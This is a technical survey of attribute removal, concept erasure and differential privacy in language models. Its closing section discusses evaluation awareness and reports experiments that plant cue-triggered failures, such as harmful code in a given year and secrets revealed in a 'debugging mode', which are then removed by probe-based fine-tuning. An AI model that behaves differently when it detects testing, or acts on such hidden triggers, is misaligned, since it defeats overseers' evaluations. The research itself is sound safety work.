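The loss also depends on the groups' relative sizes. If only 10% of applicants were men, H(S) would be 0.47 bits, and a model that hid sex would lose 0.28 bits of useful information instead of 0.6. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model can then equalise the groups by making more errors on the smaller one, so the minority may bear most of the loss even though the average is lower.

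For numerical variables, they measure information by the share of a variable's variation that the best predictor can explain from Z. If S and Y have correlation ρ, and Z explains a share a of the variation in S (up to ρ²), then Z can explain at most

(ρ√a + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − a)))²

of the variation in Y. Under a regularity condition on the data, some representation reaches this limit. Suppose the hospital predicts applicants' salaries and wants to hide their ages, and the correlation is 0.6. If Z explains nothing about age, it can explain at most 64% of the variation in salary. If the hospital lets Z explain 5% of the variation in age, the limit rises to about 84%. A small leak can therefore recover more than half of what perfect secrecy costs.

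### Hiding everything except the answer

In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. Some researchers have proposed the same principle for representations. For example, a phone would send an online service a representation of a photograph that is useful only for the requested task. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) formally define this idea for the first time and prove that it conflicts with usefulness.

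Their definition does not count what the answer itself gives away, since a person who uses the service has to reveal the answer. A representation satisfies the principle with limit γ if, for every attribute S that someone could derive from the input and the answer, with or without added randomness,

Pr[correct guess of S from Z and Y] ≤ 2^γ · Pr[correct guess of S from Y alone].

By the theorem, no such representation can provide more than γ bits about Y, whether one measures usefulness by mutual information or by the logarithm of the factor by which Z improves accuracy. Suppose Z raises accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Then, for some attribute, an attacker who already knows the answer to the task will guess that attribute correctly at least 1.8 times as often after seeing Z.

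The theorem assumes that inputs and answers have a finite number of possible values, and that every answer has some chance of being correct for every input. The second assumption is reasonable when labels are subjective or contain errors, such as whether a face looks friendly or whether a nurse will do well. If the input determines the answer, the theorem does not apply. For example, a hospital that needs only the licence status stated on a form can use an encoder that reveals only that status.

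The proof has three steps:

1. For an attacker who knows the answer, the largest possible improvement over all attributes is the maximal leakage of Issa and colleagues. One computes it using only the inputs that could have that answer.
2. By assumption, every input could have every answer. Knowing the answer therefore rules out no inputs, and the leakage is the same as for an attacker who does not know it.
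3. Maximal leakage has its own data-processing inequality, so what Z leaks about the input is at least what it leaks about Y. That in turn is at least as large as the usefulness of Z.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the second step depends only on which inputs are possible, however improbable they are. Suppose one licence record in a billion is wrong, so the form no longer determines the recorded answer with certainty. The theorem now applies to the encoder that passes on only the licence status, so an attacker can guess some attribute correctly twice as often after seeing Z. But this attribute has about a billion equally likely values, and the attacker's chance rises only from one in a billion to two in a billion. The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that anyone cares about it or that the attacker will often be right.

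Stadler and colleagues tested 12 ordinary attributes, such as smiling or having an oval face, using 13,143 labelled photographs of faces. They trained a network to predict one attribute, then gave an attacker a fifth of the photographs, with labels and the network's last-layer representations. The attacker trained a predictor for a second attribute, using the representation and the first attribute's label. For all 12 tasks, the representation improved the attacker's guesses about at least one other attribute by a larger factor than it improved the network's accuracy on its own task. A network trained to recognise smiling, for example, helped the attacker tell whether the person was white.

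They then used gradient reversal to remove whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but in every case the attacker could still find another whose leakage exceeded the network's own gain. When they used a different adversarial method on a network that predicted income from census records, leakage exceeded the network's gain for two of the four attributes they tested. They found the same pattern in a sample of 5.2 million Texas hospital records.

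These experiments are better evidence of practical danger than the theorem because they involve attributes such as race and sex. However, they compare the attacker's improvement over guessing with the network's improvement over guessing at its own task, so when the network's improvement is small, the attacker needs only a small one to match it.

Stadler and colleagues conclude that least privilege cannot offer the usefulness that local differential privacy lacks, because the same upper limit applies to both. Their proof does not fully support this conclusion. At a limit of 1 bit, local differential privacy limits accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task to 67%, while a representation that satisfies least privilege, which is a weaker guarantee, can come close to 100%.

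### Removing an attribute when the task is unknown

A company that publishes representations may not know what tasks others will use them for, so it would want to remove one attribute and keep as much of everything else as possible. Researchers call this concept erasure. Hiding the attribute is trivial if nothing else has to be kept. *MUtE* (2026) notes that mapping every representation to the same point hides the attribute but also destroys all the useful information.

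*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information about the original representation X can survive if Z must carry none about S. It assumes that X has a finite number of possible values and that each value occurs in only one group, so X determines S. Some information can then survive whenever X has more possible values than S. The maximum follows from the chain rule. Since S affects Z only through X,

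I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S).

The first term on the right must be zero, and the second cannot exceed H(X|S). For a yes-or-no attribute, H(X|S) is at most one bit less than H(X), the information in the original representation. One bit is a small loss from a representation that contains thousands, but the maximum can be hard to reach, and the bits that remain may not be the ones the task needs.

The paper's method reaches the maximum when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning they have the same probabilities attached to different values. Suppose women's representations take two values, with probabilities 70% and 30%, and men's take two other values with the same probabilities. The encoder can map each group's more common value to one code and its less common value to another. Both groups then use each code at the same rate, and anyone who knows the person's sex can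 recover the original value from the code.

If the men's probabilities are instead 50% and 50%, the paper states that the maximum is out of reach. This is true of any encoder that follows a fixed rule, but a randomised encoder can still reach it with three codes:

| Code | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (50% of each group) | five-sevenths of those with the common value | all with the first value |
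| 2 (20% of each group) | the rest of those with the common value | two-fifths of those with the second value |
| 3 (30% of each group) | all with the rare value | the rest of those with the second value |

The code reveals nothing about sex but, together with sex, it still identifies the original value. Perfect erasure is therefore possible even when the distributions are unequal, though not with a fixed rule. The greater practical difficulty is that a developer does not know the underlying probabilities and has only a sample of representations, each containing hundreds or thousands of numbers.

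If the task and the attribute are related, a developer who maximises the total information kept can lose all the information the task needs. In the nursing example, 80% of women and 20% of men are licensed, so the two distributions are permutations of each other. A fixed rule can give code 1 to licensed women and unlicensed men, and code 2 to everyone else. For both sexes, 80% of applicants then get code 1. The code carries 0.72 bits about the form, which is the maximum, but half of the people with each code have a licence, so the code is useless for deciding who may work as a nurse. The three-group scheme also keeps 0.72 bits about the form, and 0.4 of those bits are about the licence.

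*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* compares its method with earlier ones on artificial data. Linear methods, including LEACE, kept much of the information but left the attribute readable. Two nonlinear methods hid the attribute but lost much of the other information. The new method hid the attribute completely and kept as much other information as theoretically possible when the groups' distributions matched. The researchers also removed religion from representations of online comments, each made up of 3,072 numbers. A classifier using the results gave more equal toxicity scores across religions, with little extra error. Because the researchers had to estimate the probabilities for the comment data, perfect removal was no longer guaranteed.

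### What removal costs in practice

Developers who remove attributes can reasonably reply to these theorems that they usually need to hide only one attribute they can name, rather than everything about a person. If that attribute is only weakly related to the task, they expect to remove most of the information about it without making the model much less useful.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) provide a way to test this in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method, Obliviator, removes an attribute gradually. After each step, they measure accuracy on the task and the highest accuracy that any of several nonlinear probes achieves in predicting the attribute. The resulting curve shows how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in probe accuracy.

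In the tweet experiments, the attribute was the author's race, and the task was to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. When the removal procedure also had access to the task labels, the probes' accuracy on race fell to about the level of guessing, with minimal loss on either task. With the best earlier method, it had remained 12 to 13 percentage points above guessing. This supports the reply, although the sentiment data were balanced by race, so the theorem did not imply any loss on that task.

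The researchers then made race and sentiment related in the data. In their most extreme version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, and removing race reduced sentiment accuracy more than before. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the representations are related. But the theorem implies a loss of accuracy even with a perfect estimate. Data with this skew is the 80% case in the first table, where a representation that hides race completely allows at most 70% accuracy on sentiment.

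The other common test uses short biographies. The task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Some professions are mostly male or female, so removing gender unavoidably lowers accuracy on profession, but methods differ greatly in how much they lose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compares methods on the same BERT representations, after each has reduced accuracy on gender almost to chance. Accuracy on profession was 74% with the paper's own method, and 56% and 61% with two versions of Obliviator. The theorem's limit is the same for every method, so at least 13 points of the loss with Obliviator came from the method itself.

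The result also depends on the language model. With representations from the larger DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Obliviator reduced gender prediction to chance with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. Akbari and colleagues suggest that more capable models separate the two kinds of information better, and that much of the measured loss reflects what a particular model has learned. Better models can reduce that part of the loss, but not the part that comes from the relationship between gender and profession in the data. Larger models do not always make removal complete. On a Llama model, the newer method kept 81% accuracy on profession, but a probe could still identify gender about 63% of the time.

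*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports a simulation in which erasing an attribute damaged only information that overlapped with it. Each artificial input combined three numbers with an attribute that had four possible values. The researchers varied how strongly the attribute depended on the first number and kept it unrelated to the other two. At every strength, a probe on the finished representation predicted the attribute no better than guessing, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first number became harder to recover as the dependence grew, though most of it survived when the dependence was moderate.

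Overall, the curves support the reply only for approximate removal of a named attribute that is weakly related to the task. When the attribute is strongly related, removing it lowers task performance because of that relationship in the data. "Removed" here means that the probes failed to recover the attribute, and a different probe might still succeed.

### Equal decisions and failed inference

One reason to remove a sensitive attribute from a representation is fairness, which concerns whether the attribute affects decisions. Another is privacy, which concerns whether someone who sees the representation can infer the attribute.

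If Z carries no information about sex, any decision based on it is favourable equally often for men and women. For the nursing licence, equal rates would mean misclassifying at least 30% of applicants, as the table shows. A hospital that may employ only licensed nurses cannot accept that, and many people would not consider it fair. A model that uses only the licence treats equally qualified applicants alike, even though its representation carries 0.28 bits of information about sex.

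The trade-off is different if Y is the decision of past recruiters who preferred men. Hiding sex then makes the model less accurate at predicting those decisions, but the lost accuracy came from copying the recruiters' preference. The theorem measures the loss the same way in both cases, so the hospital has to judge whether it wants to preserve the relationship between sex and Y.

A model can also be fair if it retains some information about the sensitive attribute but does not use it in its decisions. In the experiments of Akbari and colleagues, a sentiment classifier's decisions differed less between racial groups as more information was removed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* warns, however, that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that insufficient erasure can give a false sense of protection. The hospital should therefore check the model's decisions, which is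 easier than proving that a representation contains no information about the attribute.

Sensitive information left in the representation is a privacy risk even if the model never uses it, because an attacker can train their own probe to extract it. If the service also reveals its answer, the attacker can infer the attribute without the representation. Anyone who learns whether an applicant has a nursing licence can guess the applicant's sex correctly 80% of the time, and a better encoder cannot prevent this. The hospital could only restrict who sees the answer or make it less precise.

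People who share their data may also worry about attributes that nobody thought to list. Removing one named attribute does not address this, and experiments by Stadler and colleagues suggest that other attributes will remain readable. This is less serious for fairness, because discrimination rules usually name the attributes they protect.

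## What differential privacy costs and covers in language models

Differential privacy limits what a language model can reveal about any one record, but it makes the model either much less accurate or much more expensive to train. In the largest model trained with differential privacy from the start, a record is a stretch of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee for everything one person wrote is much weaker.

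### Why private training needs large batches and small models

DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of a batch's clipped gradients and then divides by the batch size, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average. Suppose a model has a billion weights, each example's gradient is clipped to a maximum length of 1, and the noise in each coordinate of the sum has a standard deviation of 0.61. With a batch of 1,000 examples, the noise vector in the average is about 19 times as long as the average clipped gradient can be. With a batch of 518,000, it is about 4% of that maximum length.

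Each example needs its own gradient, so the larger batch takes 518 times as much computation per step. In ordinary training, developers can get roughly the same result from many small batches as from fewer large ones, up to a certain batch size. With differential privacy, small batches are much worse because every step adds fresh noise. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to train a smaller model or take fewer steps to use large batches.

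Larger batches also raise each example's chance of selection, which weakens the protection from random sampling. The algorithm then needs more noise for the same ε, and eventually the added noise cancels most of the benefit of a larger batch. Beyond that point, extra computing power hardly helps, and only more data or a larger ε will improve the model much.

### A scaling law for private training

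A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the resources used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words. They measured noise by the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient when the clipping limit is 1. In the example above, the ratio for the larger batch is 0.61/518,000, or about 0.0000012.

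This measure saved them many experiments. Different combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size can give the same noise-batch ratio, and they assumed that models with the same ratio would learn about equally well. They therefore trained every model with batches of 1,024, at 18 noise levels and without noise, and then calculated which combinations would produce each level.

One of the formulas they fitted to the results is

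L = E + A/M^0.47 + B/n^0.12 + C · s^0.95 · M^0.07,

where L is the loss, M the number of parameters, n the number of training examples, and E, A, B and C are constants. The variable s depends on the noise-batch ratio r:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−(ln r + 8)/1.6)).

The first three terms have the same form as an ordinary scaling law, and the last represents the effect of noise. As r rises from 0.00001 to 0.0003, s rises from about 0.1 to 0.5, then levels off towards 1, since a model that learns almost nothing cannot get much worse. The noise term also grows slightly with model size, by about 17% for a model ten times larger. McKenna and colleagues chose the form of s because it fitted the data, not for a theoretical reason. For their main results they interpolated between their measurements instead.

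Suppose 10 million people each contribute one sequence of 512 tokens, and the developer wants ε = 4. McKenna and colleagues estimate that more computing power helps little beyond about 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The best way to use that many operations is to train a 49-million-parameter model for 11,000 steps, with 220,000 sequences in each batch. The table compares this with the common rule for ordinary training, about 20 tokens per parameter.

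| | Private training, ε = 4 | Ordinary training, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 49 million | 1.8 billion |
| Tokens processed | 1.2 trillion | 36 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 26,000 | 20 |

The private model is about 36 times smaller and processes each person's sequence about 240 times. McKenna and colleagues cite a rough rule that the benefit of larger batches fades at around N√(ε/T) for N people and T steps. Here that is about 190,000, which agrees with the batch size used.

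Training on data from more people can make up for a smaller ε. In their estimates, a million people at ε = 64 give a loss of 2.82, and 10 million people at ε = 4 give 2.81. Ten times as many people therefore allow an ε 16 times smaller without reducing accuracy, although training takes slightly more computation. An organisation with a billion users can combine strong privacy with accuracy far more easily than a hospital with a few thousand patients.

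Even a very weak guarantee changes how a developer should train. At ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio for ε = 1 than the ratio for ordinary training. Adding clipping and noise to an ordinary training plan will therefore produce a poor model. In one comparison, the best private plan matched the accuracy of the best of three standard plans while using a fifth of the computation.

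The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. For 100 million people at ε = 1, extra computation stops helping at about 10²⁰ operations according to the paper's text, but at about 50 times that number according to its table. The assumption about the noise-batch ratio also failed in some tests, where smaller batches gave a lower loss at the same ratio. McKenna and colleagues could not explain this, even after repeating the experiment with separate training software.

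### VaultGemma

The largest published test of these laws is VaultGemma, a Google model with about 1 billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the data used for Google's Gemma 2 27B. The data contained 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

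Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's processors, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction from the team's revised scaling law. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, using each sequence about four times. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters.

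Even so, VaultGemma's batch was far below the size at which the benefit should fade. By the rough rule, with about 13 billion sequences, that size is over 50 million sequences per batch. This suggests that more computation could still have improved the model at the same ε. *VaultGemma*, Google Research's announcement of the model, notes that the noise also makes training less stable, so the loss can suddenly jump or stop falling.

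Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy: Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of similar size, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
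| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma paper concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This is reasonable given its results, since VaultGemma and GPT-2 each scored higher on three of the six tests they shared. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably overstates how much private training reduces performance, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training methods of Gemma 2.

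The difference on TriviaQA may be large because many trivia answers appear in only a few documents. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a few records, whether they contain a footballer's birthplace or a patient's diagnosis. If so, a private model will remain weak on obscure facts unless they appear in many training records or the model can look them up.

To test memorisation, the researchers gave each model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and continuations that differed by up to 10%. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its training text, but VaultGemma reproduced none.

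The theorem implies this result for unpredictable text that appears once. A model that has never seen such a passage has almost no chance of producing 50 tokens of it, and training with ε = 2 can multiply that chance by at most about 7.4. The test is more informative for repeated passages, where the guarantee is weaker. But a true rate of 3 in a million could still produce no matches in a million samples. A search through less likely continuations, like the one by Cooper and colleagues, might also find matches that this test missed. The test was not a privacy audit, so it doesn't establish whether the software achieves ε = 2.

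As of late 2026, no published language model trained from scratch with differential privacy appears to be larger than VaultGemma, though a company could have trained one without announcing it. McKenna and colleagues wrote that the largest private models before theirs had hundreds of millions of parameters. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credits the VaultGemma team with the first to reach a billion parameters. In a June 2026 talk about private fine-tuning, Sinha, a member of that team, still presented VaultGemma as the proof that differential privacy works at production scale (*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, 2026).

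### Protecting a sequence or a person

Google's *VaultGemma model card* claims protection for "any single training example", which matches the theorem. The technical paper's introduction goes further, suggesting that no single document or user will influence the model too much. The guarantee is much weaker for long documents, because training split them into several sequences. A document of about 10,000 tokens spans at least ten sequences, so group privacy raises ε from 2 to at least 20 for the whole document.

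Repetition has the same effect, because each copy of a document counts as a separate record under the guarantee. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, though most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. For seven copies of a sequence, ε is 14, which allows the text to make a result up to about 1.2 million times more likely. At 12 copies the additive allowance exceeds 1, so the general formula for group privacy gives no limit.

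A developer can instead treat everything from one user as a single record. At each training step, the algorithm samples users, combines the gradients from each sampled user's text into one gradient per user, and clips it. Even a user who wrote a thousand messages can then influence that step only up to the clipping limit. This requires knowing who wrote each text, which a messaging company usually does and a developer who collects web pages usually does not.

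Protecting each user also reduces accuracy more than protecting each sequence, because the number of people, rather than sequences, determines how much noise training can tolerate. Suppose a million people have each written ten sequences. At ε = 4, the best loss is 2.81 if the developer protects each sequence, based on the scaling results for 10 million records, and 4.62 if the developer protects each person, based on the results for a million. The model is then as uncertain about a missing token as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens in the first case and about 100 in the second.

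Neither guarantee gives much protection to a person many others write about. The table shows the general formula's results for a secret in three situations, using VaultGemma's ε and δ for both kinds of record.

| Where the secret appears | Each sequence is a record | Each user is a record |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence | ε = 2 | ε = 2 |
| Twelve sequences by one author | no limit | ε = 2 |
| One sequence by each of twelve authors | no limit | no limit |

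Protection per user covers people only for the text they write. In the earlier example of the hundred staff emails, it protects the staff who wrote them but not the patient they mention. It also doesn't protect a celebrity whom thousands of strangers discuss, or a private person who deleted an embarrassing post after others had copied it. Removing exact copies before training helps, but paraphrases will remain. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for each user may be necessary and that differential privacy may not be enough by itself when a model learns from user data.

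### Private fine-tuning

Most developers who want differential privacy apply it only to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A hospital could start with a model that already writes fluent English and use DP-SGD only while training it on discharge notes. The model then has less to learn from the noisy gradients, and the hospital can update only a small share of the weights. McKenna and colleagues say private fine-tuning often gives a better balance of privacy and accuracy than private training from scratch.

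Researchers have used differential privacy with several kinds of sensitive data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, for example, fine-tunes a model that suggests code on programmers' private files. *DP-SelFT* (2026) argues that the location of the noisy updates matters as well as their form, and it selects particular layers to update. Testing layers on the private data to choose among them would itself reveal information, so the method first creates artificial data with differential privacy and uses it to help choose.

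The main objection to private fine-tuning is that its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The base model may already have memorised names, addresses or medical details from the web, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security, citing Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, in support. The danger is greatest when the developer publishes the weights, because attackers can then examine them directly.

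Supporters of private fine-tuning can reply that public text needs less protection, since a model that repeats what anyone can already read reveals little that was secret. This is convincing for an encyclopedia article or a company's press release. It is weaker for a leaked medical file or a home address that an ex-partner posted, since the person concerned never agreed to publish it. It fails for a page that its author later removes, because the model may still reproduce the text.

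Private fine-tuning is still useful despite this objection. If the hospital's notes have never been on the web, its patients get the stated privacy guarantee. People in the pretraining data get no protection, and the hospital cannot add it afterwards. The hospital could instead start from VaultGemma, which was pretrained with differential privacy, but it would get a much weaker model.

### Private reward learning

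Developers often train a chatbot further on people's preferences. A person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, to give answers with higher predicted rewards. The prompts can be very personal. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Those details could identify the person even without a name.

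Some earlier methods protect only the choice between the two answers. Cho and Sun treat the prompt, both answers and the choice together as one record. They apply differential privacy only while training the reward model:

1. Use a fixed language model to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers φ, whose length is at most L.
2. Define the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, r = θ · φ, and assume that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).
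3. Learn the weights θ from the comparisons with DP-SGD.
4. When a user sends a new prompt, let the original chatbot write several answers and return the one with the highest reward.

The last step does not use the preference data again, so it adds no privacy loss. However, it requires extra computation every time someone uses the chatbot.

Clipping also distorts the reward model's gradients less than the chatbot's. The gradient for one comparison is at most 2L long, so a clipping limit of 2L leaves every gradient unchanged. When a developer trains the chatbot directly, computing the gradient involves dividing by the probability of an answer, which can be close to zero. The gradient can therefore be extremely long, and clipping may distort it badly.

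Cho and Sun prove that, under several assumptions, the chatbot falls short of the best possible one by at most about

η · d/n + η · d/(n²ε²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of values in φ, and η controls how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. Because the second term shrinks with the square of n, the theory predicts that privacy will cost little once n is well above 1/ε².

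They tested this on artificial data with 1,000 comparisons, seven values in φ and η = 1. Doubling ε from 1 to 2 more than halved the shortfall, from about 0.043 to 0.020. If the formula's hidden constants were all close to 1, privacy would account for only a thousandth of the error at ε = 1, and doubling ε would make almost no difference. The constants must therefore matter a good deal, and a developer could not use the formula alone to decide how many comparisons to collect.

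The method's advantage over other private methods depends on η. At η = 0.5 and ε = 1, its shortfall was 0.024, compared with 0.270 for a method that trains the chatbot directly on the preferences. A shortfall of 0.270 is 4.8 times the whole improvement available, so the directly trained chatbot ended up considerably worse than before training. At η = 1 the two methods were about equal. At η = 2 the direct method did better with 100 comparisons but worse with 1,000. Cho and Sun also report better results than earlier private methods on 32,000 real comparisons, using a Google model with 2 billion parameters.

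The guarantee applies to each comparison, so a user who contributes 50 comparisons is protected only at 50 times the stated ε. It also doesn't cover anything the original chatbot learned in pretraining or earlier fine-tuning.

### Differential privacy and copying

A limit on what a model depends on may also help with copyright. To prove copying, a copyright owner has to show that the new work's creator had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar. Someone who independently writes a similar work has not infringed. Companies therefore sometimes use a "clean room", in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original.

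*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) applies this idea to models that generate text or images. For each copyrighted work, the definition uses a hypothetical model trained on the same data without that work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless if the probability of producing something too similar to the missing work with that model is at most β, a very small number. The definition also covers copyrighted works that the training data never gave access to. Cohen suggests a β of around 2⁻⁵⁰, based on a rough estimate of how much original text a copyright claim requires.

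The theorem states that if training satisfies differential privacy and no copyrighted work has influenced more than one item in the dataset, a blameless user of the real model copies any copyrighted work with probability at most

(e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ,

where N is the number of copyrighted works to which the training data give access. The proof has three steps:

1. Removing a copyrighted work and everything derived from it changes at most one record, so the real and imaginary datasets are neighbours.
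2. Whatever the user finally produces, after any number of prompts, is a further processing of the model. Differential privacy therefore limits how much more likely the user is to copy the work with the real model.
3. Adding these probabilities over all N works, and including the works outside the dataset, gives the bound.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 copyrighted stories with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. With β = 2⁻⁵⁰, the bound is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the δ term. With a billion works and VaultGemma's δ, that term alone would be 11%, even if each work were a single record. A novel in VaultGemma's training data would span more than a hundred records.

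An earlier definition, near access-freeness, limits how much a work can change the model's answer to each prompt separately. Cohen proves that a model can meet this definition and still reveal a little of its training data in every answer, so a user could reconstruct the data by asking many questions. Differential privacy prevents this because it limits the work's influence on the model, and therefore on all the answers together.

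The hardest assumption to meet is that each work influences only one item. A famous novel appears on the web in quotations, reviews, parodies and pirated copies, and a developer would have to find every one that contains its protected text. This is harder than removing duplicates, because deciding whether one work derives from another requires legal judgement and knowledge of works outside the dataset. Cohen considers meeting this assumption infeasible for pretraining but realistic for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items, perhaps ones the developer commissions.

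No one, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid imitating works they know, except that writers seem to do it every day. Other researchers object that such guarantees do not match copyright law. They say the guarantees are too strict because they also limit what a model takes from ideas, facts and works out of copyright, which anyone may use, and too lenient when many items repeat the same protected text. Cohen accepts that the theorem does not capture the whole law and offers it only as a set of conditions under which copying is unlikely. The theorem covers only what users produce, so it does not settle whether a developer may train on the works.

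Cohen also proposes a rule for who pays when copying occurs. The developer would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts for both sides could examine. Developers could then choose between spending more on cleaning their data and accepting more legal risk.

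## Does hiding the test from a model change its behaviour?

Hiding the test from a model has changed its behaviour in several experiments, but not always for the better. Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in ordinary use. That prediction can fail if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested. Computer security has long had this problem. Some malicious programs check whether they are running in a sandbox, an isolated system where analysts watch suspicious software, and do nothing harmful until they are out of it.

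Evaluation awareness is the clearest experimental case of limiting what a model encodes about its environment. Let R be either "test" or "ordinary use". An experimenter can set R for each prompt by flipping a coin, which avoids the problem that a fixed fact has zero mutual information with any representation. They can then train a probe to predict R from the model's representation Z, penalise the model for the information that the probe uses, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

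How often a model suspects a test does not measure how much information Z carries about R. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes safety tests by a British government institute, measures how often models mention being tested unprompted, and separately how well they distinguish tests from real use when asked. Suppose a model suspects a test in 30% of test prompts and 30% of real ones. Its suspicion carries no information about R, so it cannot make the model behave differently in tests. Another model might never mention testing and still have representations that perfectly separate tests from real use.

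### A limit on the gap between tests and use

Suppose tests and ordinary requests are equally common, every decision passes through Z, and each action has a loss between 0 and B. The earlier inequality from mutual information to behaviour then gives

difference in average loss between tests and use ≤ B · √(2 · I(Z;R)),

with the information in nats. If a harmful action has a loss of 1 and any other action a loss of 0, the average loss is the rate of harmful actions. A model that acts harmfully in 1% of tests, and whose representation carries 0.005 nats about R, can then act harmfully in at most 11% of ordinary requests.

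The loss has to score an action the same way in testing and in use. Deleting a file does no damage in a sandbox but could be disastrous on a hospital's live system. A model that deletes files equally often in both would do far more harm in use, even if its representation carried no information about R.

The work that applied this bound to AI safety tests originally stated it in terms of mutual information, but later versions refer to extractable information, meaning what a specified kind of probe can read from the representation. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, so a probe's accuracy limits the model's behaviour only if the rest of the model can extract no more than the probe can.

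For a balanced R, each percentage point of probe accuracy above 50% allows a two-point difference between tests and use in how often the model takes an action. If the best possible probe is right 55% of the time, no action can be more than 10 points more common in use than in tests. But if the developer's probe reaches 55% and the best possible probe would reach 90%, the limit is 80 points.

### Penalising the information during training

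The same researchers developed regime-blind fine-tuning, a form of adversarial removal with R as the variable to hide. They attached a probe, a small neural network with 512 internal units, to the model's last-layer output at the final token of the text. A number α set the strength of the reversed gradient. The training changed only a small set of weights added to the model's attention layers.

They induced three failures, each linked to a cue in the prompt:

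- The model agreed with a false belief when the user's profile showed that the user held it.
- It wrote harmful code when the prompt gave a particular year.
- It revealed a memorised secret when the prompt indicated a debugging mode.

The experiments had two phases:

1. Raise α gradually while training a single model. Every ten steps, record how accurately the probe reads the cue and whether the failure still occurs. This locates the range of α in which the failure disappears.
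2. Return to the original model and train separate copies, each with a fixed α inside or outside that range. Compare them with a copy trained on the same data without the penalty.

The second phase is needed because a model that starts with almost no penalty may learn the unwanted behaviour before the penalty becomes strong. Its later behaviour could then depend on the order of events as well as on α. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B for the main experiments and repeated them with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives each model's fixed penalty strength and the results for Qwen.

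| Failure | α for Qwen | α for Llama | Failure in Qwen | Probe's accuracy on the cue in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false belief | 0.06 | 0.80 | disappeared | fell to about guessing |
| Harmful code in one year | 0.75 | 0.75 | disappeared | stayed above guessing |
| Revealing a secret | 0.50 | 0.50 | disappeared | fell to about guessing |

Qwen showed all three failures without the penalty. With the penalty, it still did the corresponding harmless task, such as writing ordinary code in the other year.

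For the harmful code, behaviour improved although the probe could still detect the year. The training may have broken the link between the year and the code without removing the year from the representation. This is a good result for safety, but the bound does not explain it, because the bound allows a large difference in behaviour when the cue is detectable. A developer who looked only at the probe's results would have concluded that the method had failed.

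In some repetitions across models, a failure disappeared at a moderate α and came back at a higher one. The researchers suggest that the stronger penalty led the model to encode the cue in a form or place that the probe did not cover. If so, developers cannot assume that a larger penalty is safer. They also cannot copy a setting from one model to another, since Llama's setting for the first failure was 13 times Qwen's.

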